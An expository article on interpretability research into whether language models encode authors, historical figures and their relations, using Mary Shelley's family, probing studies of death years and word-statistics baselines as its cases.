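# Do language models have internal representations of authors, historical figures and the relations between them?

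## What a text-trained model holds inside, and what the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all rely on such networks. Engineers train them mainly to predict the next piece of text, and nobody gives them a list of people or a family tree. Yet a trained model can name the author of *Frankenstein* and that author's mother, and can place both women in roughly the right century. Researchers in the field of interpretability examine the numbers inside a network to find out what makes such answers possible. It is partly a philosophical question whether those numbers amount to a representation of a person, or to some understanding of who she was. Many current models also train on images and sound, but the dispute is mostly about what a model can learn from text alone.

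### One family as an example

The English novelist Mary Shelley (1797–1851) wrote *Frankenstein*, which appeared in 1818. Her mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* and died eleven days after giving birth to her. Her father was the political philosopher William Godwin, and in 1816 she married the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley. Each of these people and books is an entity, a particular thing that a name picks out. A relation links two entities, and researchers usually write it as a triple:

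- (Frankenstein, author, Mary Shelley)
- (Mary Shelley, mother, Mary Wollstonecraft)
- (Mary Shelley, father, William Godwin)
- (Mary Shelley, spouse, Percy Shelley)
- (A Vindication of the Rights of Woman, author, Mary Wollstonecraft)

Together the triples form a graph, with entities as points and relations as labelled lines. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) drew graphs like this to show what a reader learns from a story, and pointed out that a language model has no dedicated place to store one. If the network contains anything like a graph, it is implicit and spread over long lists of numbers.

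The family is a useful test because its names overlap. Mother and daughter are both called Mary, and the daughter shares the surname Shelley with her husband. Her birth name, Mary Wollstonecraft Godwin, contains her mother's whole name, and "Mary Godwin" could mean the daughter before her marriage or the mother after hers. A system that relied on words alone could easily mix these people up.

"Author" also has two senses, which *Frankenstein* illustrates. Mary Shelley is a person whom texts mention, as when encyclopedias and reviews state that she wrote the novel. She is also the source of a text, and her habits of wording run through its roughly 72,000 words whether or not her name is on the title page. The first edition, published in 1818, was anonymous. Walter Scott suggested that March that Percy Shelley had written it, and Mary Shelley was not credited until a French translation appeared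 in 1821.

*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) compares how often the novel uses the most common words with how often they appear in other works by Mary Shelley and by rival candidates. With 200 words, the novel's profile was closer to Mary Shelley's (a distance of 0.642) than to her father's (0.840) or that of Percy Shelley's prose (0.938). The method identified the right author for 96% of the works it was tested on. The comparison with Percy is less secure than that figure suggests, because his prose profile consists of two early novels, and a second method wrongly attributed both to Mary. Manuscript evidence also credits him with 4,000 to 5,000 of the novel's words.

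A model could hold facts about an author without information about the author's style, or the reverse. It could complete "Frankenstein was written by" correctly and have no information about how Mary Shelley wrote. Or its internal numbers could reflect her style when it processes an unsigned page of hers, with no connection to her name.

### How a transformer processes a name

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are chunks of text that an algorithm chose because they recur often. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for non-specialists, puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words. "Mary" is common, so it is probably a single token, while "Wollstonecraft" is probably split into several, and the split varies from model to model.

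Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up at the start. Older systems such as Word2Vec stopped there, with one fixed vector per word. Researchers call this a static embedding. It reflects the company the word keeps across all the training text and takes no account of the sentence at hand, so "Mary" has the same vector in "Mary Shelley" and in "Mary Wollstonecraft". In a transformer the looked-up vector is only a starting point, which a stack of layers then revises. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

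$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, one per token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so information from earlier layers can survive to the end. In the Llama-2 models, which many of the older experiments used, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers.

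The attention step, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between tokens. From each token's vector, the layer computes three shorter vectors called a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another token's key determines a weight, and the model adds the second token's value, multiplied by that weight, to the first token's vector. A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, each called an attention head. A head draws only on the current position and earlier ones, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains.

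The feed-forward step, $\mathrm{MLP}$, works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to make it wider, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to bring it back to its original width. These matrices contain about two-thirds of the model's parameters, according to Barolo. They hold a great deal of information the model learned in training, and the step can add some of it to the token's vector.

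When a model processes the words "Mary Shelley's mother was", its activation at "Mary" cannot single out the novelist, because the model has no access to "Shelley" at that point. At "Shelley", attention can bring in "Mary", and the feed-forward steps can then add whatever training has stored for that combination, such as her century or her profession. At "was", attention can draw on both the name and the word "mother", and the model turns the last layer's vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. This account is schematic, and experimenters have had to work out which layers do what. But it explains why Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, and many others read a person's activation at the last token of the name. "Mary Shelley" and "Percy Shelley" end in the same token with the same starting vector. Apart from the effect of position, any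 difference between their activations at that token must come from the first name and from what the layers have added because of it.

Training sets all these matrices. The model reads a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. This formula contains no entities or triples. After "Frankenstein was written by Mary", a probability of 0.5 on "Shelley" gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. Training then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

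### What prediction might require

Two opposed expectations follow from this, and Gurnee and Tegmark open their paper with both. One is that such a model learns an enormous collection of correlations but has no coherent picture of whatever produced the text. The other is that it learns a world model, a more compact internal structure that mirrors how things in some domain are related.

The case that language models learn only correlations starts from the loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, not how it arrives at the prediction. *Frankenstein* and "Mary Shelley" often appear together, so associating the words is enough to predict one from the other, and a model with billions of parameters can store a great many such associations. Early failures fitted this view. Andreas recalls a story given to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, in which Janet wants to buy Jack a toy top and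 Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3 continued the dialogue with the same characters, but wrote that Jack was going to get a top and that Janet would get him one. Later models handle that story, but in 2024 Andreas still thought similar errors were easy to find.

The opposite case starts from the fact that people write about situations, which limit what they can sensibly write next. Andreas therefore treats prediction as inferring which states of the world fit the text so far, working out what could follow from them, and putting that into words. Gurnee and Tegmark add that when a model processes a person's name, the question that will follow is still unknown, so training should favour an activation that helps with any question, whether about the person's mother, books or death. Storing facts in a form the model can combine would also be useful. The triples above imply that the mother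 of *Frankenstein*'s author wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, and a model that could combine them would not need to have seen that stated.

These arguments show that a world model would be useful for prediction, but not that training produces one. Andreas concedes that the encodings in his own experiments may only record the most recent information in the text about each object. The rival view also has a weakness, because "association" can cover too much. Enough associations attached to one woman, and kept separate from those of her mother and husband, would be hard to distinguish from a rudimentary model of her. Easy questions with famous answers therefore do little to settle which view is right. The informative cases are those where the two views predict different results, such as shared names, or facts that follow from the training text but are never stated in it.

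### Four claims about Mary Shelley

The claim that a model represents Mary Shelley can mean any of four things: that text carries information about her, that researchers can recover that information from the model's activations, that the model uses it to produce answers, or that some internal state is about the historical Mary Shelley. Writers often fail to distinguish these claims, though each needs its own evidence.

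One thing carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second, which is an easy condition to meet. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the examples of smoke and fire, and of tree rings and a tree's age. In the same way, words such as "Byron" and "Gothic" near Mary Shelley's name carry information about when she lived. A researcher can check this with word counts or static embeddings, without a language model, and use the result as a baseline. If her century can be predicted from word counts, finding it inside a transformer is not very surprising.

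Whether information is recoverable from activations is a matter for a probe, a simple predictor that researchers fit to the activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. In its linear form it is

$$\hat{y} = W h + b$$

where $h$ is an activation and $\hat{y}$ the guess, say a year of death. Researchers run thousands of names through the model, save the activation at the end of each, fit $W$ and $b$ on some of the people and test the guesses on the rest. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with Llama-2 and recovered the death years of historical figures fairly well.

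A probe's success can be misleading. A probe for century might be responding to first names that went in and out of fashion. A powerful enough probe can also compute the answer itself, which is why Andreas insists on a single small matrix. Barez and colleagues describe a check in which a second probe is fitted to the same inputs with random labels, and its accuracy is subtracted from that of the real probe. If the difference is small, the real probe's score reflected its capacity to memorise. Failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or present in a form that the probe cannot read.

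Even a sound probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers need to change an activation or a parameter and watch the output. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the most common kind of intervention, activation patching, with three runs of a model. "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation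 carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, in a form the later layers could use. The same method could be applied to authors, using prompts about *Frankenstein* and *Dracula* with "Mary" and "Bram" as the answers.

A second kind of intervention removes information. If a probe has found a direction $w$ along which activations differ in some property, researchers can subtract that component,

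$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and see whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, the information probably mattered, although the subtraction may have damaged something nearby. If they do not, the model may simply hold a copy elsewhere. And an effect on the answer does not settle what the activation was doing. A patch that turns "Bram" into "Mary" might carry the author's identity, or only the identity of the book, from which later layers look up the author. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

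Information can be called an "encoding" if someone can recover it from a model's activations, and a "representation" if the model also uses it. This is close to a definition that Harding proposed in 2023, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues reviewed the word "representation" across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and found that machine-learning researchers commonly apply it more loosely, to any internal state that carries information. Gurnee and Tegmark use "represent" in their title mostly on the evidence of probes, and they say that decoding information does not establish that the model uses it.

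The remaining question is what an internal state is about. Correlation cannot settle this, because every state correlates with many things at once. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to an edge in the image, to the boundary of an object and to a bit of texture. Similarly, an activation at the end of "Mary Shelley" correlates with the woman, with a certain string of letters and with the topic of Gothic fiction. Experiments can narrow the possibilities by showing whether "Mary Godwin" and "the author of *Frankenstein*" lead to the same state, and whether later layers use that state as information about her rather than her mother. They may not be able to settle the question, because whether a name inside a text-trained system refers to anyone also depends on what reference is.

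The difference between representing an author and holding only word associations is clearest when a model makes a mistake. Harding wanted any account of representation to allow for error, though *Representation in large language models* drops that condition. Suppose a model answers that Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. If one of its states is about the novel's author, the answer is an error about Mary Shelley. If it holds only word associations, "Percy" is a fairly likely word in that context, and it is unclear whom the model has got wrong. By contrast, when Walter Scott suggested the same thing in 1818, he was clearly mistaken about a particular person.

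## How much about people is already in word statistics

Researchers use word counts as a baseline for what they find inside a transformer, so it matters how much about people can be learned from the counts alone. The idea behind such counts appears in the work of the British linguist J. R. Firth, who held in 1957 that the meaning of a word is defined by "the company it keeps". *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) traces all the usual ways of turning words into vectors back to him.

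### From counts to vectors

Suppose someone takes 1,000 short passages and counts how many contain each of four names, and how many contain each pair. These numbers are invented:

| Name (passages containing it) | Mary Shelley | Percy Shelley | Socrates | Plato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley (50) | – | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Percy Shelley (40) | 20 | – | 2 | 4 |
| Socrates (50) | 1 | 2 | – | 40 |
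| Plato (80) | 1 | 4 | 40 | – |

Raw counts favour common names, so the usual step is to compare each count with what chance would produce. Mary Shelley appears in 5% of the passages and Percy in 4%. If the names were unrelated, they would share 0.2% of the passages, or two. They share twenty, which is ten times as many. Socrates and Plato share forty passages where chance predicts four, so the ratio is again ten. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

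$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \ln \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

It is 2.30 for both pairs. For Mary Shelley and Plato, who share one passage where chance predicts four, it is −1.39.

A real table has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. To turn it into vectors, a program looks for a short list of numbers $w_i$ for each word, so that multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives roughly their PMI. Two numbers per name are enough for a crude fit here. If both Shelleys get (1.52, 0) and both Greeks get (0, 1.52), the result is 2.31 within each pair and 0 across pairs. The distances between the vectors now reflect which names appear together. Word2Vec never constructs the table, but *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result that such models learn approximately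 a compressed copy of it that keeps its strongest patterns. Because of the compression, two names that never share a passage can still end up close if they appear with similar words.

The table does not distinguish between kinds of relation, since the value 2.30 stands for a marriage in one case and for a teacher and his pupil in the other. It also cannot show who taught whom, because it is symmetric and the entry for Socrates and Plato is the same as the entry for Plato and Socrates.

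### The Harry Potter network

Hutchinson, Datla and Louwerse (2012), in *Social Networks are Encoded in Language*, tested how well such counts recover relationships between people in the seven Harry Potter novels. They counted how often the names of each pair of 56 prominent characters occurred within five words of each other. Because "Weasley" could mean Ron or his father Arthur, they searched for first names instead. This means the researchers decided whom each name referred to before they started counting. That would have been harder with Mary Shelley and her mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, because they share a first name.

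For comparison, the researchers used a character network that Muckety, a news company, had drawn by hand. Its links had types, such as friend, enemy or relative, but the researchers kept only the number of steps between two characters, so a direct link to an enemy counted as much as one to a friend. A direct link scored 1, and each further step halved the score. Harry and Ron scored 1, for example, and Harry and Percy, who is Ron's brother, scored 0.5.

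They then used multidimensional scaling, a method that arranges points on a plane so that the distances between them match a table of scores as closely as possible. This gave one map from the word counts and one from Muckety's network, and they used a form of regression to measure how well the first could be fitted to the second. The correlation was 0.43, which means the counts accounted for about 18% of the variation in the characters' positions. Characters with more links were also named more often (correlation 0.72).

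Most pairs of names rarely occur within five words of each other, so the researchers also tried latent semantic analysis (LSA). This method counts which words occur in which paragraphs and compresses those counts to 300 numbers per word. Two names can then be close because they occur among similar words. The researchers expected an improvement, but the correlation fell to 0.23, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The plot showed that one dimension mainly separated Ginny Weasley from everyone else. When they removed her and recomputed both maps for the remaining 55 characters, the correlation was 0.76.

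The strongest figure in the study depends on leaving out one of the 56 characters, Ginny, whom the researchers chose after seeing the result. Checking for outliers is reasonable here because scaling places every point relative to all the others, so one extreme point can distort the whole map. The researchers' explanation for why Ginny was an outlier is less convincing. They point out that she has 19 links, second only to Harry's 37, but that the novels name her fewer than 800 times. By their own figures, the mismatch is worse for Molly Weasley, with 15 links and 83 mentions, and Bellatrix Lestrange, with 16 links and 250 mentions.

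In Hutchinson's master's thesis, *Language Encodes Social Network Information* (2013), 52 readers who had done well on a quiz about the books rated how closely pairs of characters were related, on a scale from 1 to 6. The LSA map correlated with the map from these ratings at 0.34 with Ginny included and 0.32 without her, so the jump to 0.76 seems to be specific to the comparison with Muckety's network. Most of the other correlations for the full cast lie between about 0.2 and 0.45, which is probably a fairer estimate of what the counts recover from these books.

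The thesis applied the same design to two other series, with these correlations between the computed and hand-made maps:

| Series | Characters | Names within five words | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twilight* | 21 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| *Harry Potter* | 56 | 0.43 | 0.23 (0.76 without Ginny) |
| *A Song of Ice and Fire* | 80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

The figures for *A Song of Ice and Fire* also depend on a choice Hutchinson made during the analysis. The hand-made network needed three dimensions, and Hutchinson set aside the first because it seemed to reflect where characters lived. Still, every correlation in the table is positive, and simple counts did better than LSA in every case except when Ginny was removed. Hutchinson and Louwerse (2018) later did a similar study of three novels, *Extracting Social Networks from Language Statistics*. They again found that maps computed from the text correlated with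 networks made by experts, and that readers' estimates were similar to the computed ones.

Historians have used a related method on real people. *Six Degrees of Francis Bacon* (2016) infers who was connected to whom in Britain between about 1500 and 1700, a network with too many possible links to draw by hand. It starts from entries in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* and a table of how often each document mentions each person. As with the novels, the counts show that two people are mentioned together but not what their relationship was.

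### Places, real and invented

The Harry Potter study borrowed its method from research on geography. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, applied LSA to samples from three American newspapers and used the results to map 50 large US cities. The correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Direct counts from a trillion-word collection gave 0.32. They point out that the method finds dimensions but does not identify which way is north or south, so it cannot distinguish the correct map from one turned upside down.

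*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) repeated the analysis with Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*, and the counts predicted the longitude and latitude of cities in Middle-earth. Since neither Middle-earth nor Harry Potter exists, the method evidently recovers patterns in what an author wrote, even when the people and places named in the text are not real. A good map of Mary Shelley's circle made the same way would not by itself show that the vectors refer to anyone.

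Word statistics capture dates much as they capture places. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two historical years appear together in text depends mainly on the number of years between them, and falls as that number grows. They proved that this pattern is enough to arrange the vectors for years in order along a smooth curve, from which a linear probe can read the year. They observed such curves both in simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The vectors for months form a ring, and they kept this shape even when the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, because so many other words vary with the time of year.

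They did not test personal names, but by the same reasoning, compression should place the embedding of Mary Shelley's name near those of her contemporaries. This makes static embeddings a useful control for probes that read dates from a transformer.

### The type and direction of a relation

In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) tested whether the counts work because writers describe relationships, for instance by stating that one city is north of another. They invented maps of 20 cities, named A to T, and generated statements about every pair, such as "A is north of B" or "A is near to B". In some collections of 10,000 statements every pair came up equally often, and in others nearby pairs came up more often than distant ones. They then ran four standard methods, including LSA and a version of Word2Vec, on both kinds of collection.

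When pairs of nearby cities came up more often, the methods recovered the map in 23 of 24 cases, often almost perfectly. When all pairs were equally frequent, they succeeded in only 2 of 24, although the statements still described where the cities were. The methods had been relying on how often two names occurred together and making little use of the words "north of" between them. A different kind of model could reconstruct the maps from the evenly sampled text because it kept track of which relation linked which pair. It stored each statement separately and compared two cities by how the statements related each one to a third.

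The same probably holds for people. "Socrates taught Plato" contains both the type and direction of the relation, and a count of shared passages discards both. A program could count whole phrases instead, but it would have to recognise "Plato, a pupil of Socrates" as the same fact. In *The Social Lives of Literary Characters*, Piper, Xu and Ruths (2024) collected 13,395 annotations from human volunteers to sort interactions between characters into five types and to separate one-way interactions from mutual ones.

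Word vectors offered an early sign that a type of relation could correspond to a direction in the space of vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" often gives a result closest to "queen", so the step from "man" to "king" seems to be roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". Researchers test this with a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions, most of them about things like plurals, superlatives and nationalities.

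Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain how co-occurrence could produce this. In their model each word has a list of attributes, such as royal or not royal, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others. Independent effects multiply, and the logarithm in PMI turns the product into a sum. The vector of a word then has the form

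$$w_i = c + \sum_k \alpha_i^{(k)} u_k$$

where $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is the word's value for attribute $k$ and $u_k$ is a fixed direction for that attribute. "King" and "man" differ only in royalty, as do "queen" and "woman", so both differences equal $2u_{\text{royal}}$. Earlier researchers had noticed that analogies survive even when the word pairs in question are removed from the training text, and the model accounts for that too. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) comes to a compatible conclusion about a broad class of methods that pull together the vectors of words that occur together and push others apart.

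However, the test is easier than it looks, because scorers usually exclude the three words in the question as answers. "Man" and "woman" have similar vectors, so subtracting one and adding the other hardly moves the result away from "king", and without that rule the closest match is often "king" itself. The person asking the question also supplies the relation by giving "man" and "king" as an example pair. Accuracy varies a good deal between types of relation and improves when the vectors have more dimensions.

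Adding a fixed vector also fails to represent some relations involving people and their works. Suppose that adding one vector $d$ to any book's vector gave its author's vector. Mary Shelley wrote both *Frankenstein* and *The Last Man*, so the two books would need identical vectors. Marriage has a similar problem. If adding $d$ to Mary's vector gives Percy's, and adding $d$ to Percy's gives Mary's, then $2d = 0$, and husband and wife have the same vector. A linear relational map avoids both problems because it multiplies the vector by a matrix before adding anything.

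Word statistics can show, without a language model, that Mary Shelley was close to Percy Shelley and William Godwin. Answering "Percy" when asked about her husband and "Godwin" when asked about her father also requires distinguishing the type of relation, since both men are close to her.

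## Decoding when historical figures lived

People's names tend to occur with the vocabulary of their own times, so even word counts carry some information about when they lived. A transformer trained on the same text should do at least as well, and the question is whether it does anything more. Year of death is a convenient test because each person has only one, reference works record it for many thousands of people, and researchers can score a guess by how many years it misses. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated it with static embeddings instead of the language model and recovered much of the same information.

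### Fitting a probe to 37,539 names

Gurnee and Tegmark started from a database of notable people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They kept the 350 most famous people from each decade, which prevents recent centuries from dominating the sample. They measured fame by the ID number of each person's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and acknowledge that this measure is imperfect. The final set had 37,539 people, including Cleopatra, Dante Alighieri, Blanche of Castile and Carl Sagan.

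They ran each name through Llama-2 and saved the activation at its last token, at every layer. For a given layer, the activations of the people used for training form a matrix $A$ with one row per person, and their years of death form a column $Y$. The probe is a list of weights $W$, one for each number in the activation, which the researchers fitted by ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

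The first term is the sum of squared errors. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, a probe with 4,096 to 8,192 weights could fit many chance patterns in the training set. The scores come from about a fifth of the people, who were held out of the training set.

The score is $R^2$, which compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average year for everybody:

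$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means a probe predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse. At 60% of the way through the layers, linear probes scored 0.785 on the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, 0.804 on the 13 billion model and 0.835 on the 70 billion model. More flexible, nonlinear probes scored 0.775, 0.818 and 0.839. Because the added flexibility helped so little, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that any information about time in the activations is available in linear form.

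The scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Putting a question about the relevant fact before the name made little difference, which fits their view that training favours an activation useful for any question that might follow. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing names in capitals lowered them to a lesser degree. They also tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama-2, and its scores were much lower.

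### A timeline or a set of labels

Gurnee and Tegmark object to their own result that a probe might be adding up simpler features that the model uses. Suppose a model had a separate yes-or-no feature for each century, such as "died in the nineteenth century", and nothing that put the centuries in order. A probe could give the nineteenth-century feature a weight of 1850, the eighteenth-century feature a weight of 1750, and so on. The sum would look like a date, but the order would come from the probe, which had learned it from the years of death in its training data.

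To test this, they left out one century at a time, fitted the probe to the rest and applied it to the people from the omitted century. A probe that relied on century labels could not have learned a weight for the missing label. They scored each guess by its proximity error, the share of all people whose predicted dates fall closer to the true date than the guess does. Chance performance is 0.5. Leaving the century out of the probe's training data raised the error from 0.129 to 0.133 for the smallest Llama-2 model and from 0.115 to 0.119 for the largest.

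They made a similar check across types of people, presumably by occupation, since the dataset lists one for each person. If a model represented poets' dates along one direction and generals' dates along another, a probe fitted without generals should fail on them. The error again hardly changed, rising from 0.164 to 0.168 in the smallest model and staying at 0.149 in the largest.

These tests make a plain list of century labels unlikely. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that they don't rule out all labels, because a model could have a hierarchy of labels that ignores century boundaries, such as "Renaissance" or "Victorian". The century test is also rather easy, because the probe is still trained on people who died just before and just after the gap.

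They also reduced each activation to its principal components, the directions along which activations differ most. A handful of components recovered much of the order in which people died, but accurate dates needed many more. Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on transformers. In their theory, a year's position along each component follows a wave. The first waves are slow and place a year roughly early or late, and later ones are faster and make the date more precise. Under idealised conditions, the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of components. They confirmed the pattern with simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, though for years rather than people.

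### Time neurons

To find out whether the model uses information about time, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons that respond to it. A neuron is one entry in the widened vector of the feed-forward step. One set of weights computes its value from the activation, and another set adds its output back to the activation. They searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Some of these neurons predicted dates fairly well on their own, even though nobody had trained them to predict dates.

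They then intervened on one such neuron in layer 19 of the smallest Llama-2 model. The neuron's activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19", and set the neuron to a range of fixed values. Changing the value changed the model's most likely next digit, and so the decade, for the song, the film and the book they tried. They repeated the test on nine other neurons from the layer for comparison.

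They also set the neuron to zero while the model processed Wikipedia text, and listed the ten places where this worsened its predictions most. Only two of these were digits of a year. The other eight were parts of names or titles, such as the start of an album's title after "the group's seventh studio album". That could still be an effect of time, because a date narrows down which album is likely to come next, but the neuron's function is less clear than its label implies.

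This is evidence that the model uses information about time, but the information concerns works released since 1950. Gurnee and Tegmark showed that the model encodes when the 37,539 historical figures lived, but they didn't test whether altering a neuron changed the year of death the model gave for a figure.

### What random labels can rule out

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the check that compares a probe with one fitted to random labels, a version called a control task. Hewitt and Liang argued that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the information in the model's representations. They found that linear probes generally did much worse on random labels than on real ones, as they should, while more flexible probes often did well on both.

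The equivalent for dates is to shuffle the years among the people. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which studied the locations of cities, measured how much lower a probe's error was than its error on shuffled targets. A probe fitted to shuffled years of death can do little better than guess the average, so this measure should be close to $R^2$ when computed with squared errors.

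*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels is due entirely to the probe. It gave every word a random part of speech, and its probe still got 74% of them right, although other tests suggested that the probe itself contributed little. Success on random labels may also depend on how easily the probe can distinguish words using the activations.

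Researchers can also shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this to make sure that its probes weren't just detecting how far along a model's chain of reasoning a step came. For historical figures, researchers could shuffle years of death only among people who died in the same century. If the probe still did better with the real years than with the shuffled ones, that would show that it could order people within a century.

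Control tasks test whether a probe is memorising. They can't rule out that the information in the activations consists of word associations, since a probe trained on real labels should then still beat one trained on random labels. More generally, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) point out in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* that if different inputs always produce different activations, anything that follows from the input can in principle be extracted from the activation. A probe measures how easy that extraction is, so its result needs to be compared with a baseline.

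### The same probe on static vectors

Sebastian Ruder made a similar point in the newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, soon after Gurnee and Tegmark's paper appeared. He was not surprised that Llama-2 encoded places in a map-like way, since much older models had done so, and he thought studies like theirs should use such models as baselines. Barenholtz has now done that with the original data, using the same people, the same training and test sets and the same kind of probe, but replacing each activation with the average of the static vectors for the words in the name. For Mary Shelley, this is the average of the vectors for "Mary" and "Shelley", a list of 300 numbers that no network has processed further.

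These averages predicted year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 for Word2Vec, and 0.50 and 0.57 for two similar sets of word vectors, GloVe and fastText. Barenholtz's own run of Llama-2-7B gave 0.78, almost exactly the original figure. The transformer therefore does considerably better, but the baseline for the comparison is about 0.5 rather than zero.

Llama-2's extra accuracy comes from its layers, which process the name as a whole. If the probe reads only the looked-up vector of a name's last token, before any processing, it scores 0.31, presumably because some name endings are typical of certain periods. Averaging the looked-up vectors of all the name's tokens gives 0.52, about the same as the static embeddings, compared with 0.78 after the layers have processed the name.

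The layers might contribute information about who the person is. The averages for Mary Shelley and Percy Shelley share half their content, and so do those for Mary Shelley and Mary Wollstonecraft, who died 54 years apart. To find out how much identity matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, a method that gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. The vector for Mary Shelley's article comes from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with, not from the names she shares with other people.

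Such vectors existed for 63% of the historical figures. These are the results for the 4,707 of them in the test set:

| Vector | $R^2$ | Order within a century ($r$) | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| fastText, words averaged | 0.62 | 0.07 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per person | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
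| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

A static vector matched to the right person predicts when that person lived better than Pythia does. The difference between the vector and Llama-2-7B is within the margin of error, although Llama-2's median error is smaller. The vector encodes only what appears around that person's name in Wikipedia.

To measure how much of the information in Llama-2's activations is also in the word vectors, Barenholtz used a linear map to predict the activations from the averaged static vectors, then subtracted the predicted part from each activation. This lowered $R^2$ from 0.78 to about 0.3. Subtracting equally large random components, or using other people's static vectors, left $R^2$ almost unchanged. Simple word vectors therefore also contain most of the information that the probe uses in Llama-2.

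### What the century explains

None of the probes is good at ordering people who died in the same century (middle column of the table). Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies in placing people in the right century, and argues that a real timeline should order people within a century. Both claims depend on some arithmetic.

If deaths are spread evenly over a century, their standard deviation is $100/\sqrt{12}$, or about 29 years. The standard deviation for all the people in the table is 482 years. Someone who knew only the century in which each person died, and always guessed the middle of it, would therefore score

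$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{29^2}{482^2} \approx 0.996.$$

Barenholtz measured the share of the variation that lies between centuries and got the same figure. Because the people are spread over nearly three thousand years, a probe could have an almost perfect $R^2$ and still fail to predict whether Mary Shelley died before or after Charles Dickens. Any gain in $R^2$ must also come mostly from finding the right century, since so little of the variation lies within centuries.

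The actual probes are much less accurate than that. An $R^2$ of 0.82 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 200 years. Half of Llama-2-7B's guesses are within 84 years of the correct date, so a minority must miss by several centuries.

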